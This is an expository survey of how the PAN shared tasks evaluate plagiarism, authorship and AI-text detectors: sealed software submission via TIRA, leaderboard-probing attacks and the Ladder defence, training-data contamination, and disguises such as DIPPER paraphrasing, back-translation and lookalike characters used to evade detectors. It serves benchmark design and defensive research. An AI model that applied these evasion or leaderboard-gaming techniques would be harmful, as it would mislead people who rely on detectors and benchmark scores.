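PAN began asking teams for their software mainly to make results reproducible. In *Recent Trends in Digital Text Forensics and its Evaluation*, Gollub, Potthast and colleagues (2013) complain that after an ordinary competition nobody can try the systems on other data, or trace how a team got its answers, without rebuilding its software. In 2012 the organisers asked for software in one part of the plagiarism competition and received eleven programs. In 2013 they required it in all three of PAN's tasks and received 58.

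Each team got a virtual machine, a simulated computer on PAN's servers, with Windows or Linux and administrator rights. Teams could install whatever they liked as long as a single command started their program. The organisers then ran the programs themselves. Of the 46 teams, 39 had at least one error, 26 had two or more, and one had ten. Dealing with the 118 errors took 1,493 emails, about 26 per program.

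Gollub and colleagues sorted the errors by cause. Forty-five were input or output errors, such as a wrong character encoding or missing information, which could also have happened with run submission. Of the other 73, which were specific to software submission, 60 occurred while a program was running and 13 were problems with the virtual machines, such as too little memory or a team locked out of its machine. A program can also crash on text that occurs only in the test data, and its developers then have to fix it without seeing that text.

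In 2014 the organisers made teams responsible for running their own programs. As Potthast, Gollub and colleagues explain in *Improving the Reproducibility of PAN's Shared Tasks* (2014), under the old system the organisers had to help every team debug, often across time zones and just before the deadline. A new web page let teams start a program, watch its memory use and running time, and stop it if it hung. The organisers still check each run for missing output and error messages, which usually takes a few seconds.

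Teams did not stay away from PAN after it switched, although other organisers considering the change feared that theirs would. According to the 2019 chapter by Potthast and colleagues, the number of entries rose from 27 in 2011 to 48 in 2012 and 58 in 2013. It fell to 34 in 2017, although more teams registered that year than ever before. PAN had ended its plagiarism tasks by then, so the platform may not have caused the drop.

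The 2017 WSDM Cup, a competition with cash prizes at a conference on web search and data mining, lost far more teams. Ninety-five teams expressed interest in its vandalism detection task, 35 replied when the organisers asked which operating system they wanted, 14 got a program to run at least once, and five finished. The teams had to process gigabytes of data and write programs that exchanged data with a server while running, because cheating would otherwise have been easy. The competition's other task also required software, and 21 of 51 teams finished it, so the extra complexity was probably a bigger obstacle than submitting software. Only two teams had finished the vandalism task by the original deadline. The organisers accepted entries for another eight days, and some participants questioned whether this was fair.

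### How TIRA keeps the test data sealed

Webis' *TIRA for IR* (2024), a tutorial from the research group behind PAN's platform TIRA, dates its use of virtual machines to 2012–2022 and the use of Docker containers to 2023 onwards. A container is a package that holds a program together with the other software it needs, so that it runs in the same way on different computers. Fröbe and colleagues give two reasons for the change: the virtual machines caused the organisers too much manual work, and old programs often failed on slightly different data until somebody repaired them by hand. A submission now works like this:

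1. The team packs its detector into a container and uploads it to a storage area that other teams cannot open.
2. TIRA starts the container on the organisers' computers, attaches the test data in a form that the program can read but not change, and switches off the internet connection. The program cannot send the texts anywhere. It also cannot download a missing component, so an incomplete package fails at once.
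3. The program writes its answers to a folder, and TIRA stores them.
4. An evaluation program compares the answers with the correct ones, and the organisers decide who may see the score.

The virtual-machine version of TIRA restored the machine to its earlier state after each run, in case the program had hidden test data on the disk. PAN's 2026 watermarking task relies on the same principle, since a program must not carry anything over from inserting a watermark to detecting it.

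A program could still leak data by printing the test texts instead of its answers, so teams cannot download the output their programs produce on test data. In the 2014 version, they saw "XXX" in place of the scores and only the last 100 characters of the program's on-screen messages. At that rate, copying a news article of 3,000 characters would take 30 runs, and an organiser would probably notice.

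Organisers can close this channel too, but then teams find out about errors even later. Potthast and colleagues admit that the seal is only as secure as the operating systems and other software it depends on. For extremely sensitive data, such as medical records, they suggest teams may have to do without any feedback, because a program can encode information in even a very narrow channel.

Containers seem to have made the evaluation itself much easier to run. Fröbe and colleagues ran 50 search systems on 32 tasks, 1,600 combinations in all, in less than a week and without supervision. But these were standard systems, so the experiment doesn't show how much help a first-time team needs. In the first two competitions that used the new version, both in 2023, 71 of 170 registered teams submitted working software.

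TIRA also keeps the programs, so organisers can run old detectors on new data. In *Algorithms and Corpora for Persian Plagiarism Detection* (2016), for example, Asghari, Faili and colleagues ran nine submitted detectors on test collections that other participants had built. The archive may not stay complete, because PAN lets authors withdraw the right to use their software at any time.

### What leaderboard scores give away

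Hiding the texts and the answers is not enough if teams can ask for a score as often as they like. Every score contains a little information about the answers, and a team can add these pieces together. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on leaderboards that requires no detector at all. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no items, and somebody submits 100 answer sheets filled in by tossing a coin:

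1. A random sheet gets about 500 items right, but rarely exactly 500. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × ½ × ½), or about 15.8 items, and the average distance from 500 is about 12.6.
2. The attacker reverses every answer on any sheet that scored below half, so a sheet with 490 right answers becomes one with 510. The 100 sheets now average about 51.3%.
3. For each item, the attacker takes the majority answer. On average 51.3 of the 100 sheets have it right, with a standard deviation of about 5. The 50 votes needed for a tie are therefore about a quarter of a standard deviation below the average, and the majority is right about 60% of the time.

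The combined sheet scores about 60% on these 1,000 items and 50% on any others. When the number of sheets *k* is well below the number of items *n*, the gain over 50% is roughly √(*k*/*n*)/π. With 400 sheets the attacker would reach 69%, while 100 sheets on a test of 10,000 items would reach only 53%. Blum and Hardt's version works on the same principle but loses some information because it discards the sheets that score below half.

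Few teams would do this on purpose. But a team that keeps only the changes that raise its score is doing something similar, and may believe its detector is improving.

The usual defences are to limit the number of submissions and to round the scores. Rounding has to be very coarse to help. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, but Blum and Hardt prove that their attack still works when scores are off by as much as 1/√*n* on a test set of *n* items, which is about three percentage points for 1,000 items.

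Their remedy, the Ladder, shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a certain margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score. In the version that needs no tuning, the margin is *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the new submission and the best one so far, and *n* is the number of items. For random sheets on 1,000 items, the margin is about 2.2 points. Such sheets seldom score more than three points from 50%, so an attacker who submitted 100 of them would usually see only two or three different scores. The attacker would learn only that the other sheets did not beat the previous best by the margin.

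In a simulated attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 items, scores on an ordinary leaderboard soon became badly inflated, while scores on the Ladder stayed within the range expected from chance. Honest teams seem to lose little. When Blum and Hardt rescored the 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle contest with the Ladder, only a few places in the top ten changed, and the differences between the two leaderboards were not statistically significant. However, teams get no confirmation of improvements too small to pass the Ladder's margin.

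The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the simulation suggests. Whatever a team does, the Ladder's error grows no faster than (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), whereas an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow like √(*k*/*n*). For *k* = 100 submissions and *n* = 1,000 items, these expressions equal 0.23 and 0.32, ignoring constant factors, so the guarantee is almost useless for a benchmark of this size. The difference matters when there are many submissions. With 10,000, the first expression rises only to 0.25, while the second exceeds 1, the largest possible error.

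The guarantee also assumes one account per participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts need about ten times as many items.

A competition that shows no test scores before the deadline doesn't need the Ladder, and TIRA hides scores by default. The Ladder is more useful for a benchmark that stays open for years, though even there the leaderboard may not be badly inflated. Sculley and colleagues were surprised by research showing that the order of teams on Kaggle's public leaderboards predicted their order on hidden data very well, despite thousands of participants.

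### The gap in the Deepfake Detection Challenge

A large drop from public to hidden scores may therefore have some other cause. One example is the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which Facebook and partners ran in 2019 and 2020. Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that 2,114 participants submitted more than 35,000 models for detecting manipulated videos. A public leaderboard showed their scores during the competition. Afterwards, the organisers ran the participants' code on 10,000 videos that only the organisers had seen.

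The best model on the public data was right 82.56% of the time. The winner was right only 65.18% of the time on the hidden videos, and had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard. The models that finished second to fifth had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on that leaderboard.

Overfitting to the public scores may explain some of this, but the hidden videos also differed from the public ones. Some came from the internet, including makeup tutorials and paintings chosen to be confusing, and the organisers had distorted some videos in ways that did not occur in the public test. The proportion of fakes was the same in both sets. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) reports that models with good public scores still tended to have good hidden scores, which would be unlikely if the public ranking had mostly reflected leakage. It also reports that only 60% of submissions did at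 least as well on the hidden test as a model that gives every video a 50% chance of being fake. The measure was log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

Two hidden sets would have separated these causes, one from the same sources as the public test and one from new sources. A lower score on the first set than on the public test would indicate overfitting to the leaderboard, and a further drop on the second would indicate a domain shift. Meta had only the second kind, so the fall from about 83% to 65% shows that the detectors did worse on unfamiliar videos, but not how much of the fall came from overfitting.

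The challenge also shows that software submission can go wrong even for experienced teams. Facebook's own researchers entered without competing for prizes, and their final model is missing from the ranking because of running-time problems on the hidden data. The limit was 90 hours on a single graphics processor, and most models finished within ten hours.

### Test texts in a language model's training data

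Test data can end up in a language model's training data even if no team does anything wrong, which researchers call contamination. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they had tested contained detailed information about the contents of Kaggle's standard test sets. Fröbe and colleagues mention signs that MS MARCO, a popular search benchmark, had leaked into the language model Flan-T5, and they warn that a request not to train on test data may go unnoticed.

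Sculley and colleagues would treat a test as leaked as soon as anybody has shared it online or sent it over the internet to a model. By that standard, no published, unchanging benchmark can be secure, so they want researchers to rely on competitions in which many teams attempt a new problem at the same time. The best protection is test data that does not exist while the teams are working. In a contest on protein function, 1,625 teams made predictions about proteins that no laboratory had yet analysed. In another contest, the organisers freeze the submitted models for three months and then test them on software problems reported in the meantime.

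The authors all did this work at Kaggle, which hosts such competitions and belongs to Google, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They do discuss objections, including the complaint that a deadline shuts out good ideas that come later. They answer that combining the entries to a Kaggle contest hardly ever beats the best one, so the contest must already have extracted nearly everything useful in the data. But this shows only that the competitors had little to add to one another's work, and a method invented a year later could still do better.

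A secret test makes results harder to reproduce. The TIRA platform reduces this problem because a later researcher can submit a new detector to the same hidden test, or ask the organisers to rerun an old one, without anyone seeing the texts. This only works while somebody maintains the platform, and each new score reveals a little more about the answers.

Contamination can distort AI-text detection results in either direction. The training data of any model trained since 2021 may include the human news articles in PAN's 2024 data. Binoculars could then flag such an article as machine-written, because text that its language model has memorised is more predictable to that model. A detector built by fine-tuning a language model could instead use the memorised text to label the article as human. The generator may also have memorised the article and, when given notes on the same event, may reproduce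 some of the original sentences, which would then count as machine-written.

Organisers can easily produce new machine texts for each edition, but new human texts are harder to get. Older texts are more certain to be human-written but also more likely to be in language models' training data, while recent texts may have been written with a chatbot. One solution is for organisers to pay people to write a few hundred texts under supervision and keep them offline. If a detector wrongly flags older texts much more often than these new ones, and the two groups are similar in genre and length, memorisation is a likely reason.

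Publishing part of a test can also help expose contamination. Sculley and colleagues describe a benchmark for factual accuracy whose makers release half the items and keep the rest private. A model that does much better on the public half has probably trained on it. This comparison works only if the organisers divide the items at random.

### Detectors that cannot run in a sealed sandbox

Many detectors that people use are closed, meaning that a company runs them on its own servers and customers send in their texts. Some research systems query a commercial language model. Neither kind can run without an internet connection.

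TIRA can make exceptions by opening its firewall to particular addresses. PAN did this in its plagiarism competitions, where detectors needed a search engine too large to fit into each virtual machine, but the organisers ran that search engine themselves. With a commercial detector, every test text goes to a company that may store it or train on it. Sculley and colleagues note that many large providers let customers switch off storage of their requests. An organiser then has to trust the provider not to change its policy, and every researcher who handles the data to use the right settings every time.

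PAN's 2026 competition on reasoning trajectories avoided the problem by returning to run submission, in which teams send in their answers as files. According to that year's overview by Bevendorff and colleagues, teams could use any hardware, large open models or commercial services. PAN's *Reasoning Trajectory Detection 2026* (2026) lists 16 participating teams. The main PAN task on AI-text detection still required teams to submit software that year.

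There are good reasons for the open format. Judging whether a long chain of reasoning is safe may well require a large language model, and a university cluster may not be able to run one for every team. In 2023 TIRA had 24 graphics cards, all of a type released in 2016. The organisers could have required small models, but the results would have shown what fits on their machines rather than what current technology can do. Computing power was less of a problem in earlier competitions. At a 2017 contest on analysing sentence structure, the winning team used four processors and 16 gigabytes of memory, a quarter of what the teams in second and third place used.

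The disadvantage is that the organisers lose control of the test data. They released the test inputs on 30 March and closed submissions on 21 May, so teams had 52 days to study the inputs, label them by hand or send them to commercial models. The best scores were 0.85 for identifying the source of the reasoning and 0.75 for judging the safety of a whole trajectory, which suggests that nobody worked out all the answers by hand. But a team could still have adjusted its system after reading the inputs, and the scores would not reveal this. The inputs are now in circulation, so next year's models may have trained on them. PAN also has no programs from this task to run on a future test.

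A shorter window would have removed much of the opportunity. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a competition on recognising manipulated images and videos that gave participants 24 hours to process the unlabelled test data. The organisers then scored the best systems on a private set to check for overfitting. These measures limit hand-labelling and training on the test data, while still letting teams choose their own hardware for the main round. They do not stop teams from sending the test data to outside companies.

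To cover closed detectors, a benchmark for AI-generated text can keep two samples drawn in the same way, one smaller than the other. Detectors in containers run on both. The organisers send the smaller sample to the closed detectors once, shortly before publishing the results, and never use it as a secret test again. They can then compare all the systems on the smaller sample and keep the larger one sealed for later editions. With 1,000 texts in the smaller sample, the standard error of a detector's accuracy is at most 1.6 percentage points, small enough to show large differences between open and closed systems. The organisers should publish the test date with the scores, because a company can change its detector the next day without telling anyone.

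## Testing detectors against deliberate disguise

Sealing the test data keeps teams from learning the answers, but the texts may still be too easy. People who copy a passage or hand in a chatbot's essay often try to hide it, and a detector that works only on unaltered text is of little use against them. Organisers therefore include obfuscation, which means changing a text to make its origin harder to detect. PAN's organisers first disguised texts themselves, then asked teams to write programs to do it, and since 2024 have matched teams that disguise AI text against teams that detect it.

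### Disguised plagiarism from 2009 to 2015

For the first plagiarism competition, the organisers copied passages between books from Project Gutenberg. No program of the time could paraphrase well, so they disguised the passages by changing words at random, or by reordering words while keeping the same sequence of parts of speech. Rosso and colleagues admit that the results were unreadable. The disguised passages could test whether a detector still matched shared words in a different order, but they did not resemble anything a plagiarist would submit.

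To get more realistic cases, the organisers paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to paraphrase passages by hand. These passages made sense, but a human reader could easily spot them because they were inserted at random places in unrelated books. In the 2011 corpus, people had paraphrased only 8% of the copied passages, while programs had paraphrased 63%. Another 11% were translations from German or Spanish, and 18% were exact copies. The overall ranking therefore depended mostly on automatic disguises, and the top system was not always the best at detecting human ones. The system that Grozea and Popescu (2011) describe in *The Encoplot similarity measure for automatic detection of plagiarism* came second overall but first on the manually paraphrased cases.

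In 2012 the organisers recruited 27 writers, who produced 297 essays averaging 5,700 words. The writers searched a stored copy of the web and changed the text they reused as much as they thought necessary to get past a plagiarism detector. Some put great effort into this and others very little, so the cases varied in difficulty in ways the organisers had not planned in detail. The essays were used to test source retrieval, the search for documents that somebody may have copied from. In 2014 the best single system found about 60% of an essay's sources on average, and all the systems together found 85%. Disguise explains only some of the missed sources, because a system also had to guess the right search queries.

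For text alignment, which marks the copied passages in a pair of documents, the organisers used four kinds of copying: exact copies, random changes, cyclic translation (machine translation through other languages and back into English) and summaries. Potthast, Hagen and colleagues (2014), in *Overview of the 6th International Competition on Plagiarism Detection*, ran all 29 detectors submitted since 2012 on the same documents. Their measure, plagdet, combines three quantities:

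plagdet = F1 / log₂(1 + granularity)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the reported text that is copied, and recall, the share of the copied text the detector reports. Granularity is the average number of separate reports for each case the detector finds. One report per case leaves F1 unchanged, because log₂ 2 is 1. A detector that breaks every case into three fragments loses half its score, because log₂ 4 is 2.

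The table shows the results of four detectors, named after their first authors, and of a simple baseline:

| Detector | Exact copies | Random changes | Cyclic translation | Summaries | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanchez-Perez, 2014 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Palkovskii, 2014 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| Glinos, 2014 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Suchomel, 2013 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
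| Baseline | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.42 |

The baseline would have beaten the overall winner if the test had contained only exact copies. It found almost every character of text copied exactly, but only 4% of copied text that had been randomly changed. Although the random changes made the text unreadable, they were useful for exposing a detector that relies on long identical strings.

Summaries were much harder to detect than the other kinds. On exact copies, 25 of the 29 detectors scored above 0.8, while on summaries only four scored above 0.5. The problem was missed cases. When the winner reported a summary, it was nearly always right, but it found only 41% of the summarised text. Alignment programs start from small matches, and a summary leaves few of them.

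Several teams reacted by building the organisers' list of disguises into their programs. The winning detector had two settings and used the more permissive one if the source passage was more than three times as long as the suspected copy, since this suggests a summary. Palkovskii's program first predicted the kind of disguise and then chose its settings accordingly. Potthast and colleagues welcomed this as a new line of research, and a real plagiarism checker could well use it. But it also means the scores apply to a short list of known disguises, and a detector tuned to that list may do much worse on disguises outside it.

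The 2014 results also call for caution because the organisers reused the previous year's test data, which were already public. As a check, they built a new corpus in the same way, but with only exact copies and random changes. Palkovskii's detector came first on it and the official winner came third. This ranking is little help in judging whether anyone had tuned a system to the old test, because the new corpus left out the summaries on which the winner had done comparatively well.

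The organisers had reused the data to save time for their testing platform, and they doubted they could keep inventing disguises every year. They had already invited teams to contribute data, without much success. In 2015 they made contributing a corpus the task itself and received eight, covering English, Farsi, Urdu and Chinese. Zarrabi, Rafiei and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of Text Reuse Corpora for Text Alignment Task of plagiarism Detection*, examined five of them by hand and automatically, and rated most of the cases as fairly good. Contributed corpora need this kind of review because the organisers have not seen how the contributors made them.

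### Programs that hide an author's style

PAN's competition in author obfuscation, also called author masking, ran from 2016 to 2018. Each program received other texts by the same author as well as the text it had to rewrite. PAN's *Author Masking* sets three criteria for such a program:

- It is safe if a forensic analysis of its output does not reveal the original author.
- It is sound if the meaning of the output follows from the original.
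- It is sensible if the output is inconspicuous, so that a reader does not suspect any tampering.

A program could easily meet some of these criteria by ignoring the others. If it changes nothing, the text stays sound and sensible but is not safe. If it replaces the text with random words, no verifier can identify the author, but the result is unusable.

The organisers could measure safety with old competition entries because the TIRA platform had kept them. In *Overview of the Author Obfuscation Task at PAN 2018*, Potthast, Schremmer and colleagues (2018) tested all seven programs submitted over the three years against 44 verifiers from 2013 to 2015. They used 464 problems in which both texts had the same author. They ran each verifier on the original pair and again after each program had rewritten the disputed text, then counted how many right answers became wrong and how many wrong answers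 became right.

One person assessed quality by reading three texts from each program. They gave a school grade for readability, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (fail), and judged whether the meaning was correct, passable or incorrect. In the table, recall is the share of same-author pairs that a verifier recognises, averaged over the verifiers. The safety score is explained below.

| Program, by first author | Fall in recall, in points | Safety score | Readability grade | Meaning |
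|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castro, 2017 | 23.9 | 474 | 2–3 | incorrect |
| Mihaylova, 2016 | 21.0 | 466 | 4 | incorrect |
| Rahgouy, 2018 | 17.7 | 355 | 3 | passable |
| Keswani, 2016 | 19.9 | 297 | 5 | incorrect |
| Bakhteev, 2017 | 13.2 | 291 | 4 | incorrect |
| Mansoorizadeh, 2016 | 7.4 | 209 | 2 | correct to passable |
| Kocher, 2018 | 10.0 | 108 | 1–2 | passable |

The two programs that fooled verifiers most often also distorted the meaning, and the two with the best readability grades fooled them least often. Kocher and Savoy designed their program to make few changes so that it would preserve the text, but it shuffled sentences, probably because of a programming error, and lost marks for meaning. The three texts from Rahgouy's program got grades of 1, 3 and 4, and one of them hardly differed from the original. With only three texts per program, one unusually good or bad text could easily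 change a program's grade.

The safety score was new in 2018. In the two previous years, the organisers had calculated what share of each verifier's correct answers a program reversed, and averaged these shares. This rewarded programs for fooling bad verifiers. If a verifier recognised only two same-author pairs, reversing one of them counted as a 50% success. Under the new system, a program earns points each time it turns a right answer into a wrong one, and loses points for the opposite. The number of points depends on three things:

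1. Effectiveness is 2 × accuracy − 1, so a verifier that guesses counts for nothing and a perfect one counts fully.
2. Coverage is lower if other verifiers make the same mistakes. Two near-identical verifiers get about ½ each, so together they count as one.
3. Unambiguity is the share of verifiers that solved the problem before the rewriting, with each verifier weighted by effectiveness × coverage.

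The points for fooling a verifier are the product of its effectiveness, its coverage and the problem's unambiguity. Suppose a verifier is right 75% of the time and has one near-twin. Its effectiveness is 0.5 and its coverage is about 0.5, so fooling it on a problem with an unambiguity of 0.8 earns about 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 points. A program that reversed every correct answer would earn 1,093 points, and Castro's program earned 43% of that.

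Potthast and colleagues write that the new measure leaves the ranking unchanged, but in their own figures four of the seven programs change rank. Rahgouy's program overtakes Keswani's, and Mansoorizadeh's overtakes Kocher and Savoy's.

Even 43% may overstate how safe the best program was. In *Author Obfuscation*, Potthast, Hagen and Stein (2016) distinguish ordinary automatic identification from attacks that try to undo a disguise. All 44 verifiers did ordinary identification, and their developers had not prepared them for rewritten texts. PAN had also listed on the task page the verifiers it would use, so teams could try their programs on them beforehand.

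Teams could also abuse the option to contribute verifiers. A team could make its obfuscator leave a hidden mark in every text and then submit a verifier that outputs "different authors" whenever it finds the mark. The coverage weight limits the effect of resubmitting the same verifier many times, but it would not stop this trick if the verifier otherwise worked well. The organisers would remove such an entry if they noticed it, but they expect it to be hard to notice.

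### The ELOQUENT rounds of 2024 and 2025

The joint competition with ELOQUENT has a builder-breaker design: PAN's teams build detectors, and ELOQUENT's teams try to break them. The organisers choose a set of human texts, and ChatGPT summarises the content, genre and tone of each. The breakers' systems write texts of about 500 words from the summaries alone. The detectors then have to tell these texts from the human ones.

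In 2024 the breakers had little success. The organisers measured each set's difficulty by how far the ten best detectors fell short of a perfect score on average. According to the 2024 overview by Bevendorff and colleagues, the average shortfall was 0.049 on the hardest submitted set, which was generated with the Scandinavian model GPT-SW3. It was 0.037 on the organisers' own set, which was generated with GPT-3.5 and no special disguise, and smaller on the other three submissions. Every set fooled some detectors some of the time, but none consistently fooled the better ones.

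Much simpler changes by the organisers did more damage. Cutting the texts to 35 words made the test hardest, and three programs failed to run on such short texts because their developers had assumed a minimum length. The second most damaging change was replacing 15% of the characters with lookalikes from other alphabets.

A 35-word text contains little evidence for any detector to use, so it may be right to decline to answer. But lookalike characters leave all the evidence visible to a human reader, so a detector that fails on them has a weakness its developers could repair. The organisers also replaced characters in both the human and the machine text of each pair. Detectors did slightly better on these pairs than when only the machine text was changed, but still much worse than on the original pairs. The organisers needed this control to tell how far the detectors were reacting to the strange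 characters themselves.

The altered texts also changed the ranking. The winner, by Tavan and Najafi, scored 0.995 on the ordinary test and 0.924 over all 70 variants. A detector by Valdez-Valenzuela and Gómez-Adorno fell from second place to fourteenth, although it crashed on short texts, so the organisers had to estimate its result on them. A simple word-frequency classifier rose from ninth to third.

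In 2025 several breakers did much better. The table lists some of the sets by the mean error of all the detectors, which is 1 minus the C@1 accuracy score:

| Kind of text | Generator | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Translated into Hindi and back, second version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 |
| Translated into another language and back | Qwen3-8B | 0.62 |
| Written by an old model | GPT-2 | 0.48 |
| Lookalike characters | Qwen3-8B | 0.44 |
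| Translated into Hindi and back, first version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.28 |
| Written in the voice of an invented person | Qwen3-8B | 0.08 |
| Human texts, for comparison | – | 0.14 |

Two sets, both made by translation, therefore fooled the average detector more than half the time. The two versions of the Hindi set differ so much that a set's difficulty is hard to predict from the name of its technique. No set fooled the detectors with every text. The competition's winning detector, by Macko, also did well on the breakers' texts, while most of the others scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on them.

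Each set has only 22 texts, so a single text accounts for 4.5 percentage points. If the detectors tend to make the same mistakes, the standard error could be as high as ten points, and the difference between the two hardest sets would not be meaningful. The rise since 2024 is also hard to interpret, because the switch from pairs to single texts in 2025 made the task harder and the 2024 figures cover only the ten best detectors.

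The detectors wrongly flagged the human texts about 15% of the time. In the 2025 overview, Bevendorff and colleagues attribute these errors to two texts, an excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to language models, and write that every detector recognised all the others as human. This cannot be right, because two texts out of 22 could produce an error rate of at most 9%, and one of the submitted detectors flagged every human text in the whole competition.

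Few breakers took part in either year. In 2024, 35 teams registered and three submitted texts. In 2025, 49 registered and five submitted a total of ten sets. Many more teams built detectors in both years. The organisers are considering keeping the breaker task open all year, which would help teams that miss the deadline. But a benchmark that relied on contributions alone would have had almost no effective disguises in 2024.

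### The organisers' disguises in 2025 and a paraphraser that broke its texts

The organisers again produced their own disguised texts in 2025. They asked models to write like a young child, use alliteration or use unusual word order. They also added irrelevant words to the request, made one model's choice of words more random, and paraphrased finished texts with DIPPER, a program designed to defeat detectors.

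Paraphrasing with DIPPER was the most effective disguise. Childlike writing came second, avoiding detection in most cases, and unusual word order had a moderate effect. Alliteration, irrelevant words and extra randomness made no significant difference. The three disguises that worked were even more effective against the ten best detectors than against the whole field. Bevendorff and colleagues suspect that these detectors were fitted too closely to the ordinary texts.

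Macko's detector was an exception. The childlike style and the other requested styles did not affect it at all, but it missed 42% of the texts that DIPPER had paraphrased. That figure may overstate the detector's weakness, because DIPPER's output often contained long strings of spaces and punctuation marks and sometimes broke down into apparently random fragments. The organisers tried different settings without success, removed some of the repeated characters afterwards, and advise readers to treat the result with caution.

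A disguise that ruins the text proves little, because nobody who needs a usable essay or article would choose it, and a teacher would notice the damage without software. It is also unclear how a detector should classify a string of random fragments, which no longer has the features of AI prose that the detector was built to recognise. A single miss rate also combines the results for damaged and intact texts. Suppose half of the paraphrases were damaged, and the detector missed 70% of those but only 14% of the intact ones. Its overall miss rate would be 42%, but the rate that matters to a user would be 14%. The real proportions are unknown because nobody graded the texts.

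The same doubt applies to the breakers' sets. Their results include error rates but no grades for readability or content. One of the more difficult sets came from GPT-2, a 2019 model that writes much less coherently than its successors, so a reader might well have rejected the texts. Detectors may have misclassified them because the mistakes resembled human ones, or because the detectors had not been trained on GPT-2's output.

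The competition also included 72 texts by people who had tried to hide their personal style but had no reason to imitate a machine. The detectors still mostly recognised these as human. This is reassuring for anyone worried that unusual human writing will trigger false accusations, though 72 texts on one subject, the writer's neighbourhood, are a narrow sample.

### Disguises that became training material

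A disguise kept secret from entrants can surprise them only once. After the 2024 competition, entrants knew about short texts and lookalike characters. In 2025, Valdez-Valenzuela trained a detector on shortened texts, texts with replaced characters, and paraphrases, and came second. Macko also replaced characters with lookalikes in part of the training data, and chose between versions of the detector by testing them on texts from 18 other collections. Bevendorff and colleagues credit Macko's win to these two steps.

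The competition succeeded in getting developers to repair a known weakness. But a good score on lookalike characters in 2025 no longer showed how a detector would handle an unfamiliar disguise. The organisers could still have measured that by including a disguise that developers had not seen.

RAID, a benchmark by Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), instead publishes its list of attacks. It has more than six million machine-generated texts from 11 models in eight kinds of writing, with 11 attacks that include paraphrases, synonyms, misspellings and lookalike characters. Every detector is tested against the same attacks, so developers can see which ones defeat theirs and whether a new version has fixed the problem. Dugan and colleagues found that attacks easily fooled the 12 detectors they tested.

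A competition on RAID soon showed how quickly developers can catch up with a fixed benchmark. Dugan, Zhu and colleagues report in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) that nine teams took part, and that several of their detectors recognised more than 99% of the machine texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the human ones. The models and kinds of writing in the test had all appeared in the training data. RAID is therefore still useful for checking that a detector can handle familiar material, but a high score is weak evidence that it can handle new disguises.

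The US National Institute of Standards and Technology chose a design closer to PAN and ELOQUENT's. In the text pilot of its generative AI evaluation, which began in 2024, some teams submit summaries that their systems generate from a given set of documents, and other teams' detectors try to distinguish these from human summaries. The texts change as the generators change, so teams cannot tune their detectors to a fixed list. But a detector's score depends on which teams enter, and scores from different rounds are hard to compare. Readers can check summaries against the source documents, which gives them a practical advantage over free essays as test material.

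### Choosing disguises and checking their quality

A benchmark can combine the three approaches if it reports their scores separately. An average over all disguises would depend on how many of each kind the organisers included, as in the 2011 plagiarism corpus.

The fixed part should contain a few disguises that people are known to use, such as paraphrasing, translation and lookalike characters. Organisers can publish examples for training and apply the same disguises every year to texts from current generators. If the score falls, the cause is then probably a change in the generators or the detectors, since the disguises are the same.

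The hidden part needs two or three new kinds of disguise each year. The organisers should keep them secret beforehand, as PAN does, and move each one to the fixed part after using it. About 300 texts per disguise keep the standard error of a miss rate below three percentage points. Three disguises with 300 texts each are better than ten with 90 each, unless the aim is only to find out which disguises deserve further study.

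Contributed disguises are valuable because outsiders think of methods that the organisers do not. PAN's experience in 2015 suggests making the contribution of disguises a separate task, with its own ranking and papers. Organisers should have enough material to run the test if nobody contributes, and should include an undisguised set for comparison, as ELOQUENT did in 2024. If a team submits both texts and a detector, its texts should not count towards its detector's score, since the team could hide a mark in them for the detector to find. Several near-identical sets should together count as one set in the scoring.

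PAN's criteria for author masking also work for AI text, with one change. If a program has paraphrased an existing text, readers can check soundness against the original. If a model has written a new text from a summary, they have to check whether it covers the points in the summary. A workable procedure is:

1. Remove output that anybody would reject, such as empty texts, strings of punctuation and text in the wrong language. Count these as failures of the disguise.
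2. Draw at least 100 of the remaining texts at random for each disguise. Mix them with human texts and undisguised machine texts, and have two people grade how natural each one seems without knowing where it came from.
3. Ask other readers to compare each disguised text with the original or the summary. They should not also grade how natural it seems, because knowing what a text was meant to convey makes its faults easier to overlook.
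4. Set the pass mark before looking at any detector's results. For each disguise, publish the share of texts that pass, and the miss rate for all graded texts and for those that pass.
5. Apply the disguise to human texts as well, if this leaves a person as their author, and publish how many the detectors wrongly flag. Lookalike characters are suitable for this. Machine paraphrasing is not, because it makes the authorship mixed.

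The share of attempts that succeed is the pass rate multiplied by the miss rate among the texts that pass. If 60% of the texts pass and a detector misses 30% of those, the disguise works in 18% of attempts. A disguise with a miss rate of 80% but a pass rate of 10% works in 8% of attempts, so it is less of a threat despite its higher miss rate.

Reading several hundred texts takes a few people some days. In 2018 Potthast and colleagues considered automatic tools too immature to replace human readers. Language models can now do much of the first grading, but organisers should compare their grades with human ones on part of the sample. They should also use a model from a different family than the one that produced the disguised texts, because a model may score text in its own style too highly.

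## Keeping pace with new generators and new kinds of text

Detectors also fail on texts that nobody has disguised. A model released last month may write differently from the models in the training data, and a detector trained on novels may misjudge an email. Organisers measure this by leaving some generators, authors or kinds of text out of the training data and using them only in the test. PAN has done this in several ways since 2020, and the tests often turned out much easier or much harder than planned.

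### The verification plan of 2020 to 2022

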